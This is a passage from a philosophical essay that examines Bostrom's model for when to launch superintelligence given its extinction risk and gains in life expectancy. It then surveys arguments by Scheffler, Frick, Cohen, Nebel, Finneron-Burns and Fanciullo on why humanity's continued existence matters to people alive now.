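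His simplest model allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's population is over 30 or so. He assumes that if people survive the launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

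The general version allows for different death rates and for changes in how good life is. It uses four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence;
- m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch;
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence;
- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the yearly risk never changes, the average remaining life is one divided by that risk, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 0.025. Never launching gives q₀/m₀ in quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better when

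x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀).

Making life twice as good raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra length accounts for nearly all of the gain. If the medicine extends remaining life to only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The patient in Bostrom's comparison could also postpone the operation until surgeons improve. The 97% limit comes from comparing an operation now with no operation ever, so it does not show whether waiting five years would be better still.

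### When to launch

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let P be the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about r·P. It also means that a fraction m₀ of the population dies before the launch and loses the chance, 1 − P, of a very long life. There is a small gain from living through the extra year itself, which adds m₁. The costs and benefits balance when

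r·P + m₁ = m₀·(1 − P), so P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its current value each year, which makes r about 0.051. The formula says to launch when the risk reaches 32%, after almost nine years. Life expectancy is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Bostrom's formula gives these delays, in years, for other starting points:

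| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.6 |
| 20% | none | none | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and falls rather slowly. Fast research is soon finished, and if research is very slow, too many people would die waiting for it. In Ines's original example, where eighty years of research would halve the risk, she should launch immediately at any risk below about 72%, so accepting a 10% risk was cautious by this model's standards.

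Bostrom then considers people who care less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years of present life, and a 40-year life about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. In the example that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay grows from about nine years to fifteen.

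Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch is sufficiently better than life now, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. If later life is twice as good, the delay in the same example falls to about six years. Further improvements make less and less difference. Even if later life were ten thousand times better, waiting would still be best in the model at any risk above 52%, because people have to survive the launch to benefit.

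Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. To allow for this, Bostrom lets each additional year add less value than the one before, at a rate taken from research in health economics. This makes the best delays longer, but not dramatically.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model assumes that a launch is possible today and that research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by separating the time before anyone can build the full system from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. Researchers can study only precursors until the system exists, but then they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He supposes that safety would then improve very rapidly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, at its earlier pace for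 several years, and very slowly after that.

If that is right, a pause just after the system exists adds much more safety than an equally long pause earlier. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It is often also best to build the system sooner than people otherwise would, since the fastest safety improvements can't begin until it exists. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

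The advice follows from the assumed burst of progress, for which there can be no direct evidence until such a system exists. It also requires somebody to be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors, but he estimates that lead at a few months. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and he lists many ways those could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He concludes that the analysis by itself doesn't support any particular policy.

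Two further versions of the model change the best time to launch. In one, researchers periodically test the system, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom's imagined tests can usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the other version, the ordinary death rate changes. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might be best to wait fifty years, because most of them would still be alive then. If nearly finished AI systems made the world more dangerous in the meantime, it would be best to wait less.

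The best date also differs between people. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about fifteen years. People who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the view that people who reach seventy have had a full life and gain little from more, which would favour waiting. One reason is that old age is now so often a time of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would change. Even under present conditions, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty in one study would give up at most a month of their last year in exchange for excellent health.

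### Doubts about the medicine and the average

Readers of the paper complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary. One thought that if Bostrom had chosen a million years, an immediate launch would be best in all but extreme cases. That is true of the choice between launching now and never launching, but not of the timing model. In the running example, a million years of life would shorten the best delay only from 8.8 years to 8.2, because people already have nearly everything to gain at 1,400. A smaller medical benefit would change the delay far more. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay would be about 30 years.

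Another reader objected that Bostrom considers what would happen if medicine defeated ageing without superintelligence, but never estimates how likely that is. If it is fairly likely within the next few decades, young people would give up much less by waiting. Others suggested cryonics, which preserves the bodies or brains of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good way to lengthen the delay that is best for existing people. But he thought research on ageing had been slow, and that hardly anyone chooses cryonics even though there is some chance it already works.

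The model also includes only two outcomes, a long good life and death. Several readers feared a future in which a few people control superintelligence and treat everyone else as they like. If life in that future were as long as the good life, and as bad as the good life is good, each percentage point of its probability would count as much as two percentage points of extinction risk. A 30% chance of such a life and a 40% chance of extinction would be too much risk even on the simplest model, although the chance of death is well below 97%.

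The model also uses an average, which ignores how the benefits are distributed. Suppose that only one person in ten received the new medicine. A successful launch would still raise average remaining life from 40 years to 176, so a 77% risk of killing everyone would be acceptable under the model, even though nine people in ten would face that risk without any benefit.

A critic made the point more sharply using a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, so on the simplest model launching is slightly better than not launching. Almost anyone would call the launch monstrous, yet in the model it is equivalent to a 97% chance that everybody dies. That gamble seems worse than the launch to anyone who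 cares even a little about later generations, since the surviving 3% could at least have children.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the gamble leaves everybody equal. These are good reasons to distinguish the cases, but none of them is based on life expectancy. The critic noticed that the more elaborate models face the same difficulty. In the example where people wait until the risk falls to 32%, the model would assign the same value to a launch that was certain to kill 32% of them.

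### What existing people want

As a reader quoted earlier complained, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, as well as long lives for themselves. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. An old woman might prefer a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This may be right about relatives who are all alive, but no similar wish for an earlier launch offsets the wish for a family to continue after everyone now in it has died. Bostrom told readers that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis that counts future people. He had planned to include that analysis but set it aside.

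That answer seems insufficient, since people who already exist have this wish. Bostrom leaves the wish out because his model measures good lives by their length and quality, not because he counts only present people.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that many people would accept the trade. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. A supporter of the model could say that they are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom considers it an unattractive kind of paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on people for their own good. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and he finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent.

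Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. He argues that readers will remember the claim that a high risk of extinction can be worth taking, and that if anyone objects, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Bostrom told critics on the LessWrong thread that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is a sensible way to make progress. He had taken future people into account in earlier papers such as *Astronomical Waste*.

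He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. A critic accepted this but replied that many views lie between those two. Someone can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care whether there are any.

Even a modest concern for later generations would lead people to wait longer before launching. One reader adjusted the timing model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example that begins with a 50% risk, they would wait about 22 years instead of nine, and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%. They would still expect to live for almost 700 years. If the philosopher Samuel Scheffler is right that much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them,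 they would have some reason to wait even if they cared only about themselves.

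## How present lives depend on later generations

Bostrom's model counts how many years people would live and how good each year would be. It leaves out the possibility that a year of life is worth less when nobody will live afterwards. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that for most people it would be worth much less. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. If he is right, later generations matter to Ines even though she counts only people who are alive now. The lectures appeared in 2013 in *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

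### An asteroid and a world without births

Suppose you know that you will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed and would then lose interest in much of what they do. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent just because they would already be dead, so people must care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks few people would weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture before deciding how to feel.

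Cancer research is his clearest example. A cure may be decades away, and even one found tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. Work on political reform, new buildings and the environment would face similar problems. Artists and scholars usually have an audience in mind, and that audience would soon be gone. People who work to keep a tradition or a nation alive would know they were going to fail. Fewer people would want children. People do all these things now knowing that they may die before the work pays off, so the prospect of everyone else's death would discourage them in a way that the prospect of their own does not.

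The asteroid also kills people's children and friends, which would be horrifying by itself. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years but everyone alive can still live to a normal age. Everyone now alive in our world will die too, and no one treats that as an emergency. The only difference in the infertile world is that nobody will come after them. Dismay at that world must therefore be about the absence of successors, who aren't anyone in particular.

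Other explanations are possible. The youngest people would have no one to look after them in old age, and they might resent this enough to stop supporting their elders. Scheffler replies, persuasively, that the situation would still seem catastrophic even if robots could nurse them. People might also be reacting to the shock of a disappointed expectation. He replies that those who grew up knowing they were the last generation would probably never have gained confidence in their activities, but this is a guess.

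James imagines apathy spreading even to sex, so that the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested. Her narrator rarely gets pleasure from books, music, food or wine. Scheffler is more tentative about such pleasures than about research. He suggests that we see them as parts of a good human life, and see a human life as part of a continuing history. If so, we can't assume that a good meal would be as rewarding if that history were about to end. But he thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, that friendship would probably still matter a great deal, and that playing a game like Monopoly would be no more pointless than before.

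### Would people be right to lose confidence?

This prediction is about psychology, and people might be mistaken to lose confidence in their work. Scheffler also considers whether the work would really be worth less. Suppose a powerful being offers the people of the infertile world either a future for humanity or a drug that makes them falsely believe humanity has one. Scheffler expects that they wouldn't think the two equally good. If so, they believe that the worth of their activities, and their justification for caring about them, depend on whether anyone will actually live later. He admits that they might be wrong. He doesn't think they would be wrong about cancer research, but he is less sure about a historian who gives up a study of Bulgarian military history.

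Scheffler also claims that the survival of humanity matters to us in its own right. This goes beyond the claims above, since someone could accept them and still value later generations only because our own lives depend on them. He thinks that people facing extinction would grieve for humanity as well as for their spoiled plans.

Survival has instrumental value according to the first two claims and final value according to the third. If only the prediction about confidence is true, people just need to believe that humanity will survive, whether or not it does. A government that cared only about morale could then keep the asteroid secret. If the worth of people's work depends on later generations existing, secrecy wouldn't help, because a researcher's work would lose much of its point even if she never found out. If people care about humanity in its own right, its end would be a loss to them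 even if all their projects had succeeded. Ines can accept all three claims, because they are about what matters to people now alive.

### Four reasons to care

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, sorts people's reasons for caring into four kinds:

- Reasons of interest: people can live better lives if humanity continues, because many worthwhile activities depend on it.
- Reasons of love: many people love humanity and would be distressed if something harmed or destroyed it, as they would be about a person they love.
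- Reasons of valuation: extinction would end singing, jokes, friendships and family celebrations, and people who value such things normally want them to last.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later generations depend on us for their existence and living conditions, while we depend on them for the worth of our activities and for our peace of mind.

Scheffler calls these reasons "attachment-based" because they start from things people already care about, though he thinks humanity also has value apart from anyone's attachments.

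In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, her review of the book, Greaves asks whether the reasons of interest are merely selfish. If they are, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much attention, because quadrillions of people might never live and we would be worrying about whether we feel good about our own lives as we cycle to work. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that the reasons of interest then add nothing to the reasons of love and valuation, except perhaps a selfish one.

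This is a difficulty for the list, but less of one for Ines. She wants to know what living people would lose if humanity went extinct, and worthwhile activity is part of what they would lose. A selfish reason still counts, even if it may be a poor one to rely on alone.

Greaves also points out that reasons of love and valuation mostly describe what people care about. They don't give someone who has no love for humanity a reason to have any. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, compare this to global poverty. People in rich countries probably have reasons of their own to want less poverty, but these are trivial compared with how bad poverty itself is. Similarly, if there are strong moral reasons to prevent extinction, Scheffler's reasons may mainly help motivate people.

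Meijers and Wolters also suggest that his reasons would carry more weight if justice requires us to protect one another's ability to live a good life. If that ability depends on later generations, we would owe it to our contemporaries to make sure those generations exist. Anyone who helped to end humanity would then wrong their contemporaries, even if nobody can have duties to people who don't yet exist.

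### How far the gloom would spread

Wolf and Frankfurt doubted that people would lose interest in as much as Scheffler expects. According to *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press on Frankfurt's reply, Frankfurt thought that people value music, friendship and creative work partly for their own sake. He also expected people to react in different ways. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, likewise argues that Scheffler's two scenarios might leave much of life's value and meaning intact.

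People could also change what they do. A cancer researcher might retrain as a nurse. Lerner (2015), in *Death and the Afterlife*, mentions the suggestion that people would find great value in helping each other through the last days. With enough such activities, some lives in the infertile world might be as good as they would have been otherwise, although people would still have something to mourn. Lerner complains that Scheffler cites no psychological research. He also suspects that people in the infertile world would keep hoping for a miracle, and so wouldn't react like people who were certain of the end.

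These replies do little to weaken Scheffler's claim about cancer research, since the nurse has still had to give up the project she chose. They are stronger objections to the idea that even meals and music would lose their appeal, but he can drop that idea without weakening his argument much, because he only needs people to lose confidence in many of their activities.

Scheffler's most striking conclusion, that in one respect the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own, is harder to defend. His reason is that people carry on with their projects despite knowing that they will die, but would lose heart if humanity were about to end. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, an essay on the book, persuasively objects that nothing would matter to us without the Big Bang either, but no one concludes that the Big Bang matters more than their family. Scheffler answers a similar point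 about oxygen by saying that we also care about humanity in its own right. That difference is relevant, but it doesn't establish how much we care about humanity in this way compared with the people we love.

The Boston Review essay proposes a more direct test. In it, everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will kill the rest of humanity after the people you saved have all died natural deaths. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the strangers far outnumber your friends. The essay then tries to make the numbers more equal and admits uncertainty about what to choose.

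Scheffler asks whether you would rather die sooner and have humanity survive, or live longer as the last person on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, but mostly because he thinks a life alone would be worthless. Kolodny suggested a version without the loneliness, in which the longer option is to live to old age and have humanity end when you die. If you would still choose to die sooner, you must care about humanity's survival for some reason other than company. Some people surely would choose that, but there is no reason to think that everyone would.

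Wolf and Frankfurt objected that Scheffler hadn't shown people to be less selfish than we thought, because if extinction would make my own life worse, I have a selfish reason to oppose it. Scheffler replied that it matters little whether we call this "egoism", because people would still be surprisingly vulnerable to the fate of strangers. But whether the reason is selfish matters for decisions, because someone with only a selfish reason needs humanity to last only as long as her own activities require, which might not be long.

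### An end that will come anyway

In Woody Allen's *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's death. But humanity will certainly end someday, and people who know this still carry on with their work. Why should an end within a century make our lives empty if a more distant one doesn't?

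Scheffler suggests that people can't fit billions of years into their everyday thinking about what matters. That may explain why they are calm about a distant end, but they might still be wrong to be calm about it, or wrong to despair at a near one. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel disputes the claim that our efforts are pointless if humanity will cease to exist. Scheffler says in his reply to the commentators, which Lerner quotes, that he doesn't claim to have a solution.

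A practical project may need a long future to succeed, but it doesn't need an endless one. If researchers cure a cancer in 2080 and doctors use the cure for ten thousand years, the research has succeeded, whatever happens afterwards.

The puzzle is worse for the broader claim that people need successors for anything to matter. The Boston Review essay raises the possibility that humanity is a kind of Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Suppose no generation can live worthwhile lives unless a later generation does. Humanity will end, so the last generation's lives would not be worthwhile, and neither would those of the generation before it, and so on back through every generation.

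The way to avoid this problem is to say that the worth of a life depends only partly on later generations. Suppose 60% of it depends on nothing that comes later, and the other 40% requires at least five more generations. Only the last five generations would then lose anything, and their lives would still be worth living. People could reasonably be calm about humanity ending in a billion years and dismayed about it ending in fifty years. This fits Scheffler's view that pain and friendship would still matter even if no generations followed. But it also means that five more generations would be enough to secure the full worth of our own lives.

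### Debts to the dead

While Scheffler asks what living people would lose, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), ask what we owe to people who have already died. Suppose everyone now alive freely agreed to let humanity end. They would have no complaint, and there would be no later people to complain. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that letting humanity end would still wrong past people who made great sacrifices for posterity. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) explains that, on their view, those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living.

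Elizabeth Finneron-Burns makes two objections in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), which Fanciullo finds convincing. She thinks it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without enough support, that coming into existence can benefit a person.

Suppose a woman died in 1943 fighting to free her country for its children, who grew up free and had children of their own. If her sacrifice was worthwhile because they benefited, extinction now can't change that. If its worth also depends on benefiting everyone who might have been born later, we need to explain what those people miss by never existing. Kaczmarek and Beard could say instead that she wanted her country to last, and that we should respect her wish. But then the argument depends on what she wanted, and many people have made sacrifices only for the children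 they knew.

The argument is stronger when the benefits haven't arrived yet. Suppose someone spent forty years collecting seeds so that farmers could grow new crops after some future blight. If humanity ended before anyone used them, she would have given up those years for nothing. But one generation of farmers might be enough to make her work worthwhile. The argument would give a reason for humanity to survive longer only if each generation made new sacrifices for the next, so that some benefits were always still to come.

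### How many generations, and how many people

If Ines wanted successors just to make her own work worthwhile, she would need only a few generations of them. She would pay for pandemic monitoring today but not to prevent a disaster in five hundred years. According to the Boston Review essay, terrible global warming might be acceptable on such a view if it came late enough.

Love of humanity gives Ines a reason to look further into the future. Scheffler, quoted in Crocker (2021), writes that what matters to us is that the "chain of generations should continue", and he wants it to continue into the indefinite future. Ines might help pay for a refuge, even one with no room for her, because it could save the species she loves and many of the things she values.

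She would also care what the later generations were like. The Boston Review essay gives the example of a future in which Mafia-like families fight across the galaxy, which would hardly give our own efforts a point. Scheffler conceded to his critics that matters might be different if our successors were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, proposes that what matters is how much later people have in common with us. If so, our reasons may get weaker as our descendants change. Scheffler, who is more accepting of change, expects later people to have some values we wouldn't welcome, but thinks we would still want humanity to survive.

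None of this gives Ines much reason to want a very large future. Meijers and Wolters point out that Scheffler's view may imply indifference to how many people there are, as long as they flourish. Tom thinks a future with ten billion people in each generation is a hundred times better than one with a hundred million, if both last equally long and the lives are equally good. Someone who wants the chain of generations to continue gets what she wants in either future. She may prefer a longer chain, but she needn't think one ten times as long is ten times as good.

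Scheffler's reasons therefore don't support Tom's method of multiplying the number of future lives by the change in risk. They could persuade Ines to protect humanity from extinction, but not to fill other planets with people, unless living on a second planet would make the species safer.

They would also affect Ines's decision about the anti-ageing technology, but how much depends on which of them she accepts. If the launch failed, everyone would die at once, so nobody would live through years of discouragement. Some unfinished work would come to nothing, but if the launch succeeded, people might live long enough to finish much of that work themselves. A person who wanted successors only for the sake of her projects could still find the launch attractive. But if Ines loves humanity, she would lose something in a failed launch that no number of extra years for her and her contemporaries could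 replace.

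## Humanity valued for its own sake

Ines has this reason only because she loves humanity, and someone without that love might not regret a peaceful extinction. Some philosophers think there would still be something to regret. According to Fanciullo, Scheffler also recognises "attachment-independent" reasons, which come from the value of humanity itself and so should apply even to people who feel nothing for it.

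In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) bases his whole account on humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. He contrasts two answers to why we should ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value.

### Frick's argument

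Frick compares humanity to natural wonders, cultures and great works of art, which many people want to protect whether or not anyone gets any use out of them. We can set out his reasoning like this:

1. Humanity has final value because of its special capacities. These include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history.
2. Responding properly to something with this kind of value includes being disposed to make sure that it survives.
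3. Humanity survives only if there are new people to replace those who die.
4. So we have a reason to make sure there are later generations, even if nobody would be worse off without them.

Frick thinks this reason would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if our descendants' lives were not worth living. He wants humanity to flourish and sees much less point in a humanity that "grimly soldiers on".

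The argument also gives no reason to make the population as large as possible, because we can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more of it. Suppose a hundred billion people could live either in one generation followed by extinction, or in ten generations of ten billion. If extinction is bad only because it prevents good lives, and the lives are equally good either way, neither history is better. Frick can prefer the ten generations because humanity lasts longer.

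Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds a gap in this reply. There is only one humanity, so the point about not wanting more of a thing must be about individual humans. But if we can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we can respect it while letting the species die out. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion, and her own comparison suggests a way to avoid it. The Great Sphinx can last without any new Sphinxes, whereas a forest lasts only if new trees grow as old ones die. Keeping a forest requires planting trees, but not as many as the land will hold. Frick can similarly say that the value lies in humanity itself, and that we need enough new people to keep it going. It is unclear how many people that takes, just as it is unclear how many trees make a forest.

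### Keeping what already exists

The claim that final value calls for preservation needs more support. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Mogensen groups him with Frick. Cohen thinks a person who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one mistreats the old statue by caring only about the beauty it contained. Someone who would replace humanity with a slightly happier species seems to make the same mistake.

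In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) agrees that we should care about the statue as well as its beauty, but doubts that this rules out the exchange. Suppose you own one of Princess Diana's dresses and lose it while acquiring another that is just as valuable. You might value both dresses for their own sakes and still have little to regret. Nebel also thinks that we don't have reason to preserve everything with final value. Nobody has a reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

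Scheffler's attachment-based reasons avoid some of these problems, because we can't yet value a replacement that doesn't exist. But as Nebel points out, there also seem to be reasons to preserve great works of art and ecosystems even if nobody appreciates them. Similarly, a last generation that didn't care about humanity would have no attachment-based reasons to preserve it, so Scheffler also needs the attachment-independent reasons.

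Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, preservation is good for it. He thinks this can be true of ecosystems and friendships as well as people. If it is also true of humanity, it explains two parts of Frick's view. Prolonging a miserable existence wouldn't be good for humanity, so we would have no reason to do it. And if, as many philosophers think, nothing can be better off for having come into existence, we would have no similar reason to create a second humanity.

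It is hard to say what is good for humanity, apart from what is good for people. Nebel suggests that a chalk drawing on a pavement may be better off if it lasts for a while, but no better off if it lasts forever, because the artist meant it to fade. Nobody designed humanity to end on a particular date, but it still isn't obvious that lasting a billion years would be better for it than lasting a million.

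Bader (2013), in his review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, raises a different problem. He reads Cohen as giving existing things some extra value because they exist. Suppose humanity is worth 10, plus an extra 3 because it exists, and a happier species that could replace it would be worth 12. Humanity's total is 13, so we should keep it. But once the new species existed, it would have its own extra 3 and be worth 15, more than humanity's 13. Someone who had rightly opposed the replacement should then be glad that it happened. Bader thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. It could then be wrong to destroy humanity to make room for a better species, even if the result would be a better world.

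Even someone who only wants to bring about the best outcome may be able to agree with Cohen about many cases. Sass (2021) notes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can count historical significance as a source of final value. A replacement species wouldn't have humanity's history, so it might be worth less even if its members were happier.

### What would have to survive

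If we want to preserve humanity, we need to know what counts as humanity. The simplest answer is the species *Homo sapiens*, which survives until its last member dies. Finneron-Burns tests this answer with several cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves survivors who can feed themselves and have children but are too few to rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, which ends art, science and complex language. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. In a fourth, no biological humans remain and machines do everything valuable that humans did, either because people have copied their minds onto computers or because AI has become conscious.

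She compares three definitions, which classify the cases differently:

| | Humanity is the species | Humanity is abilities, achievements and flourishing | Humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors who can't rebuild | survives | ends | ends |
| A virus that destroys reason | survives | ends | ends |
| Wretched lives for everyone | survives | ends | ends |
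| Machines with human abilities | ends | survives | ends |

Finneron-Burns prefers the definition in the last column. On her account, a future of intelligent machines without any humans is no better than human extinction.

Including flourishing in the definition of humanity has the odd result that if everyone were miserable for a century and their grandchildren then recovered, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It seems better to say that humanity existed all along but was in a terrible state, which also leaves room for a reason to help it recover. Frick's view works more naturally if flourishing is part of what makes humanity worth preserving, rather than part of the definition.

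Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity means, but one of his cases suggests that it involves more than the survival of the species. He imagines successive generations that know nothing of earlier ones, so each has to start from scratch. He thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. If so, humanity is partly like a culture, which lasts only if each generation passes it on. Machines that remembered human history and continued human arts might then preserve more of humanity than biological humans who had forgotten everything.

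Toby Ord's reason for caring about humanity also allows for successors. As Finneron-Burns reports, he emphasises that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and he would count any new moral agents we gave rise to as part of humanity. This view requires the survival of something like a community of beings who can recognise what is valuable and act on it. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) proposes such successors for a case where the Earth becomes uninhabitable for carbon-based life. They would be silicon-based beings that inherit human-like thinking without being copies of particular people's minds.

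Even someone who cares mainly about biological humans might welcome these successors if the alternative is that nothing survives. They are harder to accept when humans could have continued. Finneron-Burns mentions an argument by the philosopher Derek Shiller that if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. She thinks anyone who objects has to explain why human bodies matter, apart from what humans can do with them. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter to us that our own kind does these things, even if who does them makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

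This explanation depends on our kinship with other humans, so it again relies on an attachment like Ines's. Cohen's bias towards existing things gives a reason against replacing humanity that doesn't depend on that feeling, since humans already exist and the proposed successors don't. But it isn't a reason against gradual change. A forest can survive while its mix of trees slowly changes, and humanity could presumably survive gradual change too.

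### Fanciullo's objection

Anyone who thinks humanity has value of its own has to weigh that value against the quality of people's lives. Fanciullo argues there is no good way to do this. To keep the comparison simple, he imagines that humanity goes extinct peacefully in about 2200, after the last generation has lived out its life. Nobody dies prematurely, so the question is whether it would be better for more people to live afterwards.

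Suppose first that all the later lives would be barely not worth living. Fanciullo expects Frick and Scheffler to say that extinction would be better, since both want people to flourish. Now suppose that we improve the lives one at a time until all of them are barely worth living. Survival is then better than extinction. Fanciullo imagines an indefinitely large number of lives, but ten are enough to show the problem. Count each life that is barely worth living as 1, each life that is barely not worth living as −1, and extinction as 0:

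| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Total well-being | Humanity's own value must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | more than 10 |
| 1 | 9 | −8 | more than 8 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | more than 6 |
| 3 | 7 | −4 | more than 4 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | more than 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | more than 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 or more |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 or more |

The last column gives the value humanity must have, on top of people's well-being, for survival to be better than extinction. If only well-being counts, survival becomes better when the sixth life improves, but it should become better sooner if humanity also has value of its own.

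A defender of Frick might say that survival is never better than extinction when total well-being is negative. Survival would then be better with five good lives but not with four, so humanity's own value would be at most 2, which is only the difference between one person having a slightly bad life and a slightly good one. Fanciullo thinks there is hardly any point in believing in a value that small.

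Suppose instead that survival becomes better than extinction when the third life improves. Humanity's own value is then more than 4 and at most 6. But nothing seems to justify placing the change at the third life rather than the second or fourth. Fanciullo concludes that any particular value in this range is arbitrary. A defender might reply that humanity should survive even if all ten lives are slightly bad. Fanciullo could then make the lives worse until the defender preferred extinction, and repeat the argument from there.

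The argument that the value must be tiny assumes that humanity's own value stays the same however people are doing. Frick could deny this and say, for example, that humanity is worth 1,000 when total well-being is zero or more, and nothing when it is negative. Survival would still become better than extinction when the fifth life improves, but humanity's value would be large enough to justify great sacrifices on behalf of a population that was doing well. However, making one life slightly worse could then destroy 1,000 units of value. Frick could avoid this sudden drop by having the value fade gradually as lives get worse. He would then have to say how quickly it fades, and any exact answer would again look arbitrary.

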